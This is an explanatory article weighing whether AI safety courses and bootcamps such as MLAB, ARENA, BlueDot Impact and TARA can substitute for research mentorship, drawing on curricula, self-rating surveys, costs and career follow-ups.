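# Can courses and bootcamps replace one-on-one mentorship in AI safety?

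## What mentors do, and how courses try to do it without them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act on aims their makers never intended. Dewi Erwan, co-founder of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, estimated in an October 2026 interview on the organisation's blog that two to three thousand people work on AI safety full time, and only some of those have the experience to train anyone else. Far more people want to join the field. BlueDot Impact says on the page for *AGI Strategy*, the course where most of its students begin, that it has trained 12,000 people. ARENA, a five-week course in London, had 571 applicants for its summer 2026 run, of whom 27 started.

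In most sciences, newcomers learn research as apprentices, usually by doing a PhD under a supervisor. AI safety has a shorter apprenticeship called a fellowship, in which participants do research under a mentor for several months. A mentor here is an experienced researcher who regularly supervises a newcomer's own research project. Each mentor can take on only a few people at a time, so fellowships grow only as fast as the supply of willing mentors. Courses are meant to get around that limit, and judging them is easier after breaking down what a mentor does.

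A mentor corrects mistakes and explains things, such as why a training run failed or what a paper's main equation means. A mentor also gives the work structure and keeps the newcomer motivated, often just by expecting to see something at next week's meeting. Mentors help choose research questions, because newcomers mostly lack what researchers call "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and decide what to do next without guidance. Finally, a mentor vouches for the newcomer to employers, who otherwise have little evidence to judge them by. One person need not do all four jobs. In university laboratories, older students already do much of the explaining, which suggests that at least this job does not need a senior researcher.

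### MLAB and the case for small exercises

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, built the first of the well-known technical bootcamps, which are full-time courses of a few weeks based on practical exercises. Its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) ran for three weeks in January 2022. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, by Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, promised teaching by engineers from alignment organisations and a curriculum by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the commercial coding school App Academy. Shlegeris had been a student at App Academy, so the format had roots outside research. Twenty-eight people took part, and Redwood ran a second round that August with room for about 40.

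A day at MLAB began with a lecture and readings. Participants then spent most of the day pair programming, in which two people solve one coding exercise at one screen. Redwood Research told applicants to the second round to expect about eight hours of this a day, five or six days a week, and warned that not everyone would finish every part. Redwood wanted people who were already strong programmers and comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, so the course taught machine learning rather than programming.

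Paid teaching assistants (TAs) helped participants through the course material but did not supervise original research. Redwood asked that TAs either already know the material or have a month free beforehand to study it. This suggests that a good programmer can become a useful TA in a month, which is too short a time to train a research supervisor. Participants from one round are also obvious candidates to staff the next.

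Rio P announced a condensed version of the course for about ten people in Oxford, with a day-by-day plan that shows the exercises most clearly. On the first day, participants practise PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, by writing a program that renders images from simulated rays of light. They then build an image-recognition network, followed by their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each of a network's internal numbers during training. By the end of the first week, they have built a small GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and are generating text with it. The second week covers mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs, and then reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

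In *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Shlegeris said that reproducing a published paper's results was a poor way to start learning the field, though it was common advice at the time. Reproducing a big paper may take a week, and the experiments can run for hours before they succeed or fail. When one fails, the learner often has no idea why. Learners can find out much sooner whether a small component works. For example, they can write the code for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and check that it behaves the same as the public version. Shlegeris estimated that the whole model takes about 150 lines, and the learner can skip the hard part, which is training it.

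This argument about feedback applies directly to mentorship. Someone reproducing a paper alone needs an expert to tell them what went wrong. A reference copy of GPT-2 mostly removes that need, because learners can check their own version against it. But this works only for skills where there is a right answer to compare against, and how serious that limit is depends on what makes research hard. In the same interview, Shlegeris said he had moved from thinking machine learning was about intuitions to thinking the hard part was the engineering needed to run experiments, though he admitted he was deliberately exaggerating. If he is roughly right, drilling small pieces of code addresses the main bottleneck. If the bottleneck is taste, the drills prepare people for research without teaching them much about which research to choose. Redwood also acknowledged in its announcement that the design partly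 reflected beliefs about research that were slightly unusual among machine learning people.

Redwood Research stopped after two rounds and had no plans for a third, but the exercises had a longer life than the bootcamp.

### ARENA's five weeks

Callum McDougall, who had attended the second MLAB, founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its curriculum drew on MLAB and on a self-study course by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. Hilton's course covers topics such as transformers (the network design behind modern language models), scaling laws, reinforcement learning and interpretability, with papers to read and a substantial exercise for each. Hilton expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor. One reason is that the course has no official solutions, so a learner whose model doesn't improve cannot tell whether the code is wrong or the model is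 too small. ARENA kept much of the subject matter but broke it into steps the size of MLAB's and provided solutions.

The summer 2026 programme, ARENA's eighth, ran as follows:

- 25–29 May: neural network fundamentals, including PyTorch, optimisation and backpropagation. This week was optional, though only two people skipped it.
- 1–5 June: transformers and mechanistic interpretability. Participants build and train a transformer, then reproduce results from well-known interpretability papers.
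- 8–12 June: reinforcement learning, from classical methods up to the techniques that companies use to train language models on human feedback.
- 15–19 June: evaluations, or tests of what a model can and will do. Participants work out what threat they are testing for, write the test, and run it on models and on AI agents.
- 22–26 June: capstone projects, alongside careers talks and advice.

For its eighth run, ARENA also added material on AI control, which is about getting safe work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm.

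A single exercise gives a better idea of how the teaching works. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall describes turning Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition* into a set of problems. Superposition is a trick by which a network stores more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions to put them in, by letting their directions overlap. Each feature *i* has a direction, a vector W*ᵢ*, and the paper measures how much of a dimension that feature has to itself:

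D*ᵢ* = ‖W*ᵢ*‖² / Σ*ⱼ* (Ŵ*ᵢ* · W*ⱼ*)²

Here Ŵ*ᵢ* is W*ᵢ* scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to every other scores 1. Two features of equal length pointing in opposite directions share one dimension and score 1/2 each. Five spread evenly around a circle score 2/5 each. In Anthropic's notebook, this calculation was inside a function for drawing plots, where a reader could run it without noticing it. McDougall made it a separate exercise in which readers write the function themselves.

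Suppose a learner forgets to scale W*ᵢ* to length one. With two opposed vectors of length one, the function still returns the right answer, 1/2, so the learner sees nothing wrong. With two opposed vectors of length two, the right answer is 4/(4+4), again 1/2, but the faulty function returns 4/(16+16), or 1/8. An automatic test is a short program that runs the learner's function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. If the inputs include vectors of different lengths, the test catches the mistake in a second or so, while a mentor would have caught it at the next meeting.

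The test shows only that something is wrong. To find out why, the learner has hints and then a solution, which McDougall annotates heavily so that students can follow what each piece of code does. The places where McDougall got stuck while reproducing the paper probably became hints, so students who get stuck in the same places can learn how an experienced person got past them. McDougall also tries to end each section on a result worth seeing, such as a plot or some output from a language model, which helps a little with motivation.

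McDougall decided that dimensionality was worth calculating and chose which papers deserved exercises, so the student doesn't have to make either decision. McDougall left out causal tracing, an influential method for locating where a model stores a fact, partly because few people were still working on it and partly because the exercise would require careful execution but contain few separate ideas. Research taste consists of judgments like these, and the student benefits from them without practicing how to make them.

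ARENA loosens the structure as the weeks go on. For the seventh run, in January 2026, it told applicants that some chapters would move from core exercises to a choice of problems, and that in the last week they would choose a research paper and reproduce its results, or possibly extend them. This is the task Shlegeris advised beginners against, but participants do it after they have practiced with the exercises. ARENA promised "guidance and mentorship" for the project, with TAs still available. But the project lasts only a week, so participants have little time to find out that they chose a bad question.

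Much of the rest of the programme provides structure and contacts. At the end of each day participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with the people they work best with. ARENA runs inside the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office it shares with research organisations such as Apollo Research, and the eighth run had at least two guest speakers a week from the second week on. Participants could also talk one-to-one with former participants who now work in the field. These contacts don't amount to a reference from a supervisor, but participants can meet people who hire.

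ARENA's intake makes its results harder to judge. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. Of the 26 people who finished its eighth run, twelve had or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Many of them would presumably have done well anyway. Judging a course therefore requires estimating its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. One way to do this is a near-miss comparison, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it.

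### BlueDot: readings, discussion and a project

BlueDot's courses grew out of a Cambridge reading group that was working through technical safety papers. Newcomers kept getting lost and not coming back, while the regulars explained the same basic ideas again and again. Erwan and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, put together a curriculum to teach newcomers the basics. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people applied to the second round. It became the alignment course of AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot used for its courses for some years.

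The format needs no code. Participants do set readings each week, then discuss them in a small group led by a facilitator, who need not be an expert. A project followed the weeks of readings. A session document from AI Safety Fundamentals describes it as four weeks of self-directed work in a new group, with support and feedback from peers. The options included research and writing, learning a relevant skill, or starting something new. Participants had to pick their own question from the start, and the main check on it came from other newcomers.

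When there is no test to run, facilitators have to correct participants in conversation. Chris Strahle's August 2026 guide for BlueDot Impact facilitators recommends writing your own answers to the session's exercises beforehand, so that you can compare participants' answers with them. These answers serve the same purpose as Shlegeris's reference copy of GPT-2, but the comparison is looser because two good answers to a question about AI strategy may have little in common. Much of the remaining advice concerns structure. Strahle sends reminders two days ahead, asks people to keep their cameras on, and asks anyone who arrives unprepared to reschedule. Little in the guide requires a research career. Strahle, who leads groups on biosecurity, is a medical doctor by training and a former management consultant.

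BlueDot Impact now advertises something more expert than that for AI safety. Its current free courses include *AGI Strategy*, *Technical AI Safety* and *Frontier AI Governance*, and people who finish the technical course can apply for its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*.

| Course | Total hours | What each unit or week involves | Who leads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AGI Strategy* | 25 | 3 hours of reading and writing, 2 hours of discussion | An "AI safety expert" |
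| *Technical AI Safety* | 30 | 2–3 hours of reading and writing, 2 hours of discussion | An "AI safety expert" |
| *Frontier AI Governance* | 40 | 4–5 hours of readings and exercises, 2 hours of discussion | A Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance |
| *Project Sprint* | 25 | Work on one's own project, 1-hour group check-in | An "AI safety expert" |

The three taught courses come in a part-time version of five or six weeks and an intensive version of five or six days. The technical course is a survey, and BlueDot Impact lists units on training safer models, detecting danger and understanding how AI thinks. Thirty hours is not enough to train an engineer, and BlueDot describes the course as a map for people who already have technical skills.

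The governance course adapts the format for people coming from law, government or industry, or moving from engineering into policy. An early version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, was for policymakers, policy researchers and technical people who wanted to contribute to governance. The current one requires no technical qualification, and its exercises resemble policy work more than laboratory work. BlueDot Impact has participants prepare briefings, map who holds power over frontier AI, and debate rival proposals. In the last unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, they write down what they now believe and what they think needs doing, then list their skills and contacts. They use these to choose one action for the next 30 days and write a six-month plan. Then they ask the discussion group, friends or the chatbot Claude for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong.

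A mentor would have that last conversation with a newcomer over several months, knowing both the person and the field. Peers can spot a vague plan but are less likely to know whether other organisations have already tried it. BlueDot Impact's course does not include a full-time research placement, according to its course page. BlueDot rejects about 75% of applicants and looks for people who have already begun to engage with frontier AI governance, so participants are new to the work but usually know something about the subject.

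The Project Sprint comes closest to mentoring. BlueDot says its mentorship there "focuses on scoping and refining your project ideas, not teaching you to code", so the expert helps with work that ARENA's tests cannot assess. But each participant shares a one-hour weekly check-in with about eight others, which leaves under seven minutes per person on average, although BlueDot also promises quick answers to questions along the way.

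BlueDot also tries to do some of the vouching. It scouts for promising people during the technical course and introduces them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships. The readings are free online, but *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (Li-Lian Ang, 2026) gives access to a community of more than 8,000 people as the first reason to apply.

### Other courses, and studying alone

Several programmes combine these elements differently. The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* is closer to a university course, with recorded lectures and assignments on topics such as making models robust and monitoring them for faults. ML4Good runs short residential bootcamps in other regions that combine coding with discussion of AI risk. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* has lectures in the morning and pair programming for the rest of the day. Participants build a small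 GPT-2 from scratch, then reproduce a paper or two.

People can also study without a programme. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* divides the path to a research engineering job into levels, each with its own goals and resources. ARENA publishes its materials for anyone to use at their own pace, because it has far more applicants than places and thinks the field needs ways of teaching that scale. One solo learner logged 42.7 hours on the material in *ARENA learning experience* and skipped the ray-tracing exercise, judging it too advanced to be necessary. Studying alone is the only arrangement here without a human helper, and it also lacks the schedule and contacts that a programme provides.

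Every taught programme still has people to help participants, in similar ratios. The Oxford version of MLAB planned two or three TAs for just under ten participants. Four people shared the TA work for 26 participants at ARENA's eighth run, and BlueDot assigns one facilitator to a group of about eight. TAs and facilitators are easier to find than senior researchers, and participants do a good deal of the explaining to each other, unpaid. But courses still rely partly on expert researchers. McDougall, who took turns as a TA at ARENA's eighth run, works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and ARENA has credited its success to having "some of the best in the field" as TAs and advisers.

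Courses also tend to bring back individual attention. Participants in ARENA's eighth run suggested bookable one-to-one sessions with TAs, and ARENA plans to make changes of this kind. In late summer 2026, BlueDot Impact tried a four-day residential course, *Context Week*, in which 24 participants drafted memos about their careers, got feedback on their plans and discussed them one-to-one with facilitators and people working in the field.

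## What participants say they learned

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert) before its course begins and again on the last day. All 26 people who finished the summer 2026 run answered both surveys. ARENA found that their average rating rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 in mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations.

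The gains were larger for specific tasks. Participants' confidence that they could build a DQN agent, a type of reinforcement learning system best known for learning Atari games, rose from 3.3 to 7.9. The task ratings are probably more reliable than the broad ones. Broad skills like "reinforcement learning" are hard to rate, but the course teaches this particular method, and an agent either learns to play its game or doesn't.

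Earlier groups gave similar answers:

| Run | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Estimated time to learn it all alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 weeks |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 weeks |
| ARENA, January 2026 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 weeks |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 weeks |

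In every group, the average gain in each subject was between 2.4 and 3.6 points, so one unusually good group can't explain the results. But people who have just finished a course may rate themselves generously, which would inflate the gains in every group.

### What the ratings can't show

ARENA gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, but its evidence of what they learn in the course comes from their own opinions. It also has no comparison group, and participants this experienced would presumably have learned something useful in those five weeks without the course.

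ARENA also selected these participants from a large pool, partly for their programming skill. Selection doesn't create the gains, because the survey compares each group with itself. But strong programmers probably learn this material faster than most people, so a course that admitted a wider range of people would be unlikely to get the same results.

Another problem is that people's standards change as they learn. Someone who has never trained a reinforcement learning agent might rate themselves 4 out of 10, then discover a month later how much there was to know and wish they had said 2. Some participants in the autumn 2025 run told ARENA that their ratings might understate their progress for this reason.

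ARENA responded by adding a question to the final survey that asked participants how accurate their first ratings now seemed. In January 2026, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. That summer, most participants thought their ratings had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and only two thought they had overestimated. So inflated starting scores don't seem to have hidden much progress in the summer group. If anything, its starting scores were a little low, which would make the gains look too large. This check is only partial, because it relies on another self-assessment and doesn't test the final ratings.

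Self-ratings leave considerable room for error. ARENA's summer group rated itself a point lower in reinforcement learning at the start than the January group had. ARENA doubted that the summer group was weaker and suggested that its many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. That is plausible, but if modesty can shift an average by one point, it can account for a third of a three-point gain.

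A short practical exam at the start and end of a course would measure much of what participants learned, and ARENA already writes automatic tests for its exercises. Giving the same exam to rejected applicants would also allow a comparison between participants and those who narrowly missed admission.

### How long it would take alone

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level by themselves. The summer 2026 averages were 2.6 weeks for neural network fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, or 9.6 weeks in all. These estimates cover four weeks of the programme and leave out the fifth, which participants spend on a project. Participants therefore think they learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. ARENA compares the 9.6 weeks with all five weeks of the programme,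 which is less fair because it includes the project week.

In its report on the autumn 2024 run, ARENA explained that its question about studying "alone" meant studying with ARENA's materials but without TAs, lectures or pair programming. If participants still understand the question that way, they have the same exercises and solutions in both cases, and the time saved comes from the other people and the schedule. The 2.4 figure is then a rough estimate of what a classroom adds to a good written curriculum. It doesn't measure how ARENA compares with a mentor, because participants have no mentor in either case.

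Much of the classroom's value seems to come from the TAs. Participants in the summer run rated the teaching 8.7 out of 10, and several praised the TAs in particular, whom they could call over through Slack. About ten people criticised the morning lectures, most often for going too fast, while a similar number praised them. Pair programming divided people most, although many thought it was the best way to learn the material. One participant in the autumn 2025 run told ARENA that a TA sometimes did little more than listen while the participant talked through a problem, and that this helped. So at least some of a TA's work doesn't require much expertise.

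Participants' estimate of how long the interpretability material would take to study alone was lower in the summer than in January (3.2 weeks) or the previous autumn (3.5 weeks). Some summer participants reported getting only about halfway through the material, so they may have had less to relearn. Better AI tutors seem a less likely explanation, because they should also have made reinforcement learning easier to study alone, and that estimate rose from 3.0 weeks in January to 3.3 in the summer.

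The evaluations week had the smallest estimated time saving in all five runs since autumn 2024, with estimates of 1.3 to 1.6 weeks of independent study to match one week of teaching. ARENA says this is because people could have learned much of the material on their own. That fits the parts of the week that resemble ordinary software work, such as sending requests to a language model or using a standard testing library. In 2024 ARENA concluded that the week needed harder material.

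The summer participants' complaints suggest another explanation. They told ARENA that the evaluation exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak. An automatic test can confirm that an evaluation runs, but a person has to judge whether it measures anything worth knowing. If the week taught little of this judgment, participants might need only 1.3 weeks to match what they learned, even if good judgment takes years to develop. They also finished with a higher rating in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, which could mean that they learned the subject well or that they had fewer chances to find out they were wrong.

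One participant wrote that ARENA's main benefit, rather than speed, was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". ARENA agrees that this is an important part of what it offers. If so, estimates of how many weeks people would need to learn the material alone leave out those who would have given up early.

### TARA: the same material on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) offers a cheaper version of that structure. It began in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025, for people who couldn't leave their jobs or studies for a full-time course. Participants met in person every Saturday for 14 weeks, from 9:30 to 5:00. After an hour's lecture, they worked in pairs on ARENA's exercises. They covered about one day of ARENA's curriculum each week and studied for about three and a half hours between sessions. They spent the last three weeks on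 a project. Covering all of ARENA's material at this pace would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left some out, including reinforcement learning.

One TA, Dan Wilhelm, taught participants in both cities remotely. TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants without interviewing them, so it was far less selective than ARENA. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project, which 19 did.

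TARA asked those 19 how likely they would have been to complete ARENA's curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of them put their chances at 30% or lower. At face value, about eight of the 19 would have finished without the course. But TARA asked only people who had just finished, and they may have been thinking of ARENA's whole curriculum, which is more than TARA had taught them. So the gap between 41.8% and TARA's completion rate of about 90% probably overstates the course's effect. Still, many of these participants, who were motivated enough to give up 14 Saturdays, doubted that they would have managed alone.

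A fixed day, a partner and a refundable deposit gave TARA participants much of the motivation that a mentor's weekly meetings provide, without requiring a senior researcher. TARA rotated partners every week, and some participants felt that differences in skill held them back. Most participants (84%) were very or extremely satisfied with the help they received on their projects. Even so, the organizers thought that offering ready-made project proposals might improve the results, which suggests that choosing and scoping a question remained a weak point.

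The first round cost 899 Australian dollars per participant. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* acknowledges that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, so a round that paid everyone would cost much more.

TARA has since grown, accepting about 75 people in six cities for its first 2026 round, according to its founder (*Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*). For that round, it planned to give each remote TA about 26 participants across two cities. For the second round, TARA's technical programme manager advertised the TA job at 80 Australian dollars an hour for about 13 hours a week, and candidates had to have completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum (*Zac Broeren's Quick takes*). With groups of the same size, that comes to half an hour of a TA's time per participant each week, costing about 40 dollars.

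Broeren also reported that of the 15 graduates TARA tracked from 2025, nine found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is encouraging for a part-time course, but the count leaves out four other graduates, and some of the nine might have found those positions anyway.

### Attendance, projects and exams

Course records are harder to inflate than self-ratings. Only one of the 27 people who started ARENA's latest run dropped out. Two older online courses, which no longer run, lost far more participants, and their organisers kept unusually frank accounts of what went wrong.

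The Center for AI Safety ran Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme mainly for undergraduates, in summer 2022. Woodside, who managed it, counted 63 graduates and 41 dropouts, so about 104 people started and 61% finished, even though the programme paid stipends of about $500 a week and TAs held a combined 16 office hours a week. Many students had assumed that the stated workload of 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration.

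Most students did well on the final exam, which is better evidence of skill than a self-rating. But they took no exam at the start, so the results can't show how much they learned on the course. Plagiarism can also make graded work unreliable, and Woodside suspected 19 students of it. Every graduate completed the programme's survey, because they had to do so to receive their final stipend, but the survey left out the four in ten students who had quit.

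Woodside's account also shows where the programme needed more people. It had too few TAs to lead small discussion groups, so students often sat in online breakout rooms without a facilitator, and some found that the others had turned their cameras off. Woodside decided not to hold discussions that way again. Struggling students couldn't always get their questions answered in open office hours, so Woodside recommended bookable sessions with TAs. ARENA's participants made the same recommendation four years later.

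Some participants stopped attending BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course even though it had facilitators. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that attendance at the eighth session was 67%, down from 71% in the March round, possibly because BlueDot had added a week. Half the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. BlueDot's current technical course is shorter and is followed by a separate project course, so these figures may not apply to its students now.

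The increase in projects followed several changes to the course. BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, and had them set goals and report on their progress. Jones wasn't sure which change had caused the increase, but many participants said the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability. Like TARA's Saturdays, the sessions kept people working without a mentor.

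The projects also seemed to improve. Judges rated 56% of them high quality, up from 42% in March, but BlueDot had begun hiring judges through a formal process for the later round, so the standard may have changed too. Participants were less satisfied with the technical help. Some got little from their peers' feedback because those peers worked on different topics, and people often wanted more support when their code failed.

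BlueDot also tried to assess research taste, mainly by looking at participants' projects. Jones thought the proposal template had helped quite a lot, but judged that most of them had gone from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

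## What participants did afterwards

The most detailed career record for any of these courses covers a 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications, offered places to 342 people, and later tried to find out what all 342 were doing. When they applied, 18 of them were working on AI safety. About two years later, 123 of them (36%) were working on it more or less full time.

BlueDot took the first number from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. It got the second by searching LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and by surveying alumni in January 2024. Alumni with good news are more likely to answer a survey, and looking everyone up avoids that bias. But BlueDot's own staff decided who counted, and there must have been borderline cases, such as engineers at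 AI companies whose work is only partly about safety.

BlueDot divides the 105 newcomers (the rise from 18 to 123) into two groups. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they planned a different career or had done no career planning. BlueDot compared those plans with what they did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says the course helped this group find good roles sooner and do better in them.

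BlueDot writes "most of the 20" but counts all 20 in its conclusion, so 20 is the upper end of its own estimate of how many people's careers the course redirected. That is about 6% of the 342. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside study of a different programme, found that a similar share, 8 of 101 people, had plausibly changed direction. The split could also be wrong in the other direction, because applicants to an alignment course have a reason to exaggerate their interest in alignment careers. A few of the 85 may have been less committed than their forms suggested.

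The timing makes it harder to credit the course. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months after these people applied, and interest in AI safety grew quickly afterwards. Some people who had no plans to enter the field in January 2022 would probably have reconsidered by 2024 even without a course.

A simple check would be whether people who attended most sessions were more likely to enter the field than those who dropped out early. It wouldn't settle the question, since keen people attend more, but finding no difference would be some evidence that the course had little effect. BlueDot can't do this for 2022 because it didn't reliably know who had attended or done the readings. It now tracks both. It also says the 2022 course was much worse than its current ones, with a static list of readings and a few open-ended discussion prompts. If so, either a fairly basic course had a large effect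 or most of these people were already heading into the field.

The follow-up doesn't report how many of the 123 went through a fellowship or had another mentor between the course and the job. For anyone who did, the course came before mentorship and didn't replace it.

### What a newcomer cost

BlueDot puts the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. The cost per newcomer depends on how many of them the course gets credit for:

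| Newcomers credited to the course | Number | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | about £1,400 |
| Everyone with no earlier interest in an AI safety career | 20 | about £7,500 |
| Three-quarters of those 20, as one reading of "most" | 15 | about £10,000 |

Even £10,000 would be cheap for someone who then spends years in the field. The last two rows also leave out the 85 people whom BlueDot thinks it sped up, and BlueDot doesn't say by how much. If each of them started six months sooner, the field gained about 42 years of work, at a cost of about £3,500 per year of work, counting no other benefit. If they started a week sooner, the field gained less than two years.

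BlueDot doesn't say what the £440 covers. It says two people spent two weeks evaluating applications and one person spent three months on logistics, which makes about 17 weeks of staff time. At a salary of £60,000 a year, that would cost around £20,000, well below the total. It isn't clear whether the rest included pay for facilitators or for Ngo's work on the curriculum.

The figure presumably leaves out the students' own time. BlueDot Impact's later courses took about five hours a week for two or three months. If the 2022 course was similar and everyone attended, the students spent around 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. But the count of newcomers also leaves out anyone who entered the field through local groups that used BlueDot's curricula to run their own courses. In its review of 2023, BlueDot estimated that there were more than 100 such groups.

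### The 25% claim

On its current home page, BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted, or explain how it found out what they were doing.

BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, according to the same page. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, about as many people as Erwan thinks work full time on AI safety worldwide. BlueDot's home page gives the number of people working to make AI go well as "only a few thousand". So the claim can't easily mean that a quarter of all alumni moved into full-time AI safety jobs, unless nearly everyone in the field came through BlueDot or many alumni have since left it.

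The claim could still be true in several ways. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and a government adviser or an engineer at an AI company might have an impactful role without appearing in a count of the field. The 25% could cover only one selective course or only the graduates who answered a survey. Most alumni also graduated recently. BlueDot had only about 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses by the start of 2024, and some of the latest haven't had six months to find a role.

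About 31% of the 2022 group entered the field over roughly two years. A quarter within six months would be considerably faster, and in a far larger student body. This is possible because there are more jobs now, but the new figure, unlike the 2022 one, has no stated method. I would give the 25% very little weight until BlueDot publishes its definition and the number of people the figure is based on.

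### Jobs after ARENA and MLAB

ARENA's figures are more modest and easier to interpret. On the last day of the summer 2026 run, ARENA asked its 26 participants where they stood:

- Six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, starting within four months.
- Six were in at least one hiring process.
- Eight were applying for roles.
- Five planned to apply later.
- One was heading for related work where AI safety meets biosecurity.

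All six people with jobs had received their offers before the programme began, so ARENA may help them do those jobs better, but it didn't get them hired. Of the six in hiring processes, two were there as a direct result of spending five weeks at ARENA and its London office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because they could still be rejected.

Only two of the 26 people had promising leads, but the survey came too early to find much more. Applications take months, and participants had spent the previous five weeks doing exercises. A follow-up a year later would show much more about the 13 who were applying or planning to.

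ARENA may also affect careers by helping people decide whether to work in AI safety. Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, though only four called the shift significant. ARENA points out that discovering the field doesn't suit them would also be useful to participants, and a five-week course is a quicker way to find out than a PhD.

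The first MLAB led to jobs more directly. Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants, and a fourth turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, which leaves about nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that smaller group, Redwood made offers to nearly half of them.

Redwood also hired three people who had been TAs. They knew the material when they started, so Redwood probably didn't hire them for what the bootcamp had taught them. The three weeks served as a long job trial for both TAs and participants. Redwood could see how people wrote code, got stuck and worked with a partner, which is much of what a mentor would report in a reference. A course can do that part of a mentor's work when the employer runs it, but BlueDot and ARENA have to persuade other organisations to trust their judgment of participants.

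Six hires from one short bootcamp is a good result for an organisation looking for staff, but it doesn't show whether Redwood would have found the same people, or others just as good, through an ordinary job advert.

### Would it have happened anyway?

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 of the field's talent programmes, including BlueDot and ARENA. None had published results for a comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a group of participants started. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

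Most of the 17 were fellowships or other programmes built around supervised research, so there is no good estimate of what mentorship adds to someone's career either. Nobody can tell from placement rates whether a course does better or worse than a mentor, because a fellowship that places most of its alumni may have admitted people who were already close to getting jobs.

The audit covers only what programmes have made public. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a large fellowship, replied that the funder Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal investigations of MATS but had not published them. But Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), about a funding round for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, reports that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their outcomes. The funder is considering a project to set clearer standards.

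Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there without the programme and the employer wouldn't have filled the job with someone equally good. For example, if a bootcamp persuades a physicist to apply for a job at a safety organisation and the physicist gets it, the organisation has gained a researcher if it would otherwise have left the post empty. But if the runner-up was just as good and now works outside the field, the field is no larger.

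BlueDot's 20 redirected students are weak evidence about the first condition. None of the career figures here measure the second, because that requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. Redwood was unusually well placed to answer, since it was both the teacher and the employer.

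### Comparing near misses

For the first condition, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected. Oversubscribed programmes usually score their applicants, and the last person admitted is probably not much better than the first person turned away. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale and reassessed them later. The ratings typically changed by more than a point, so small differences in an application score don't mean much.

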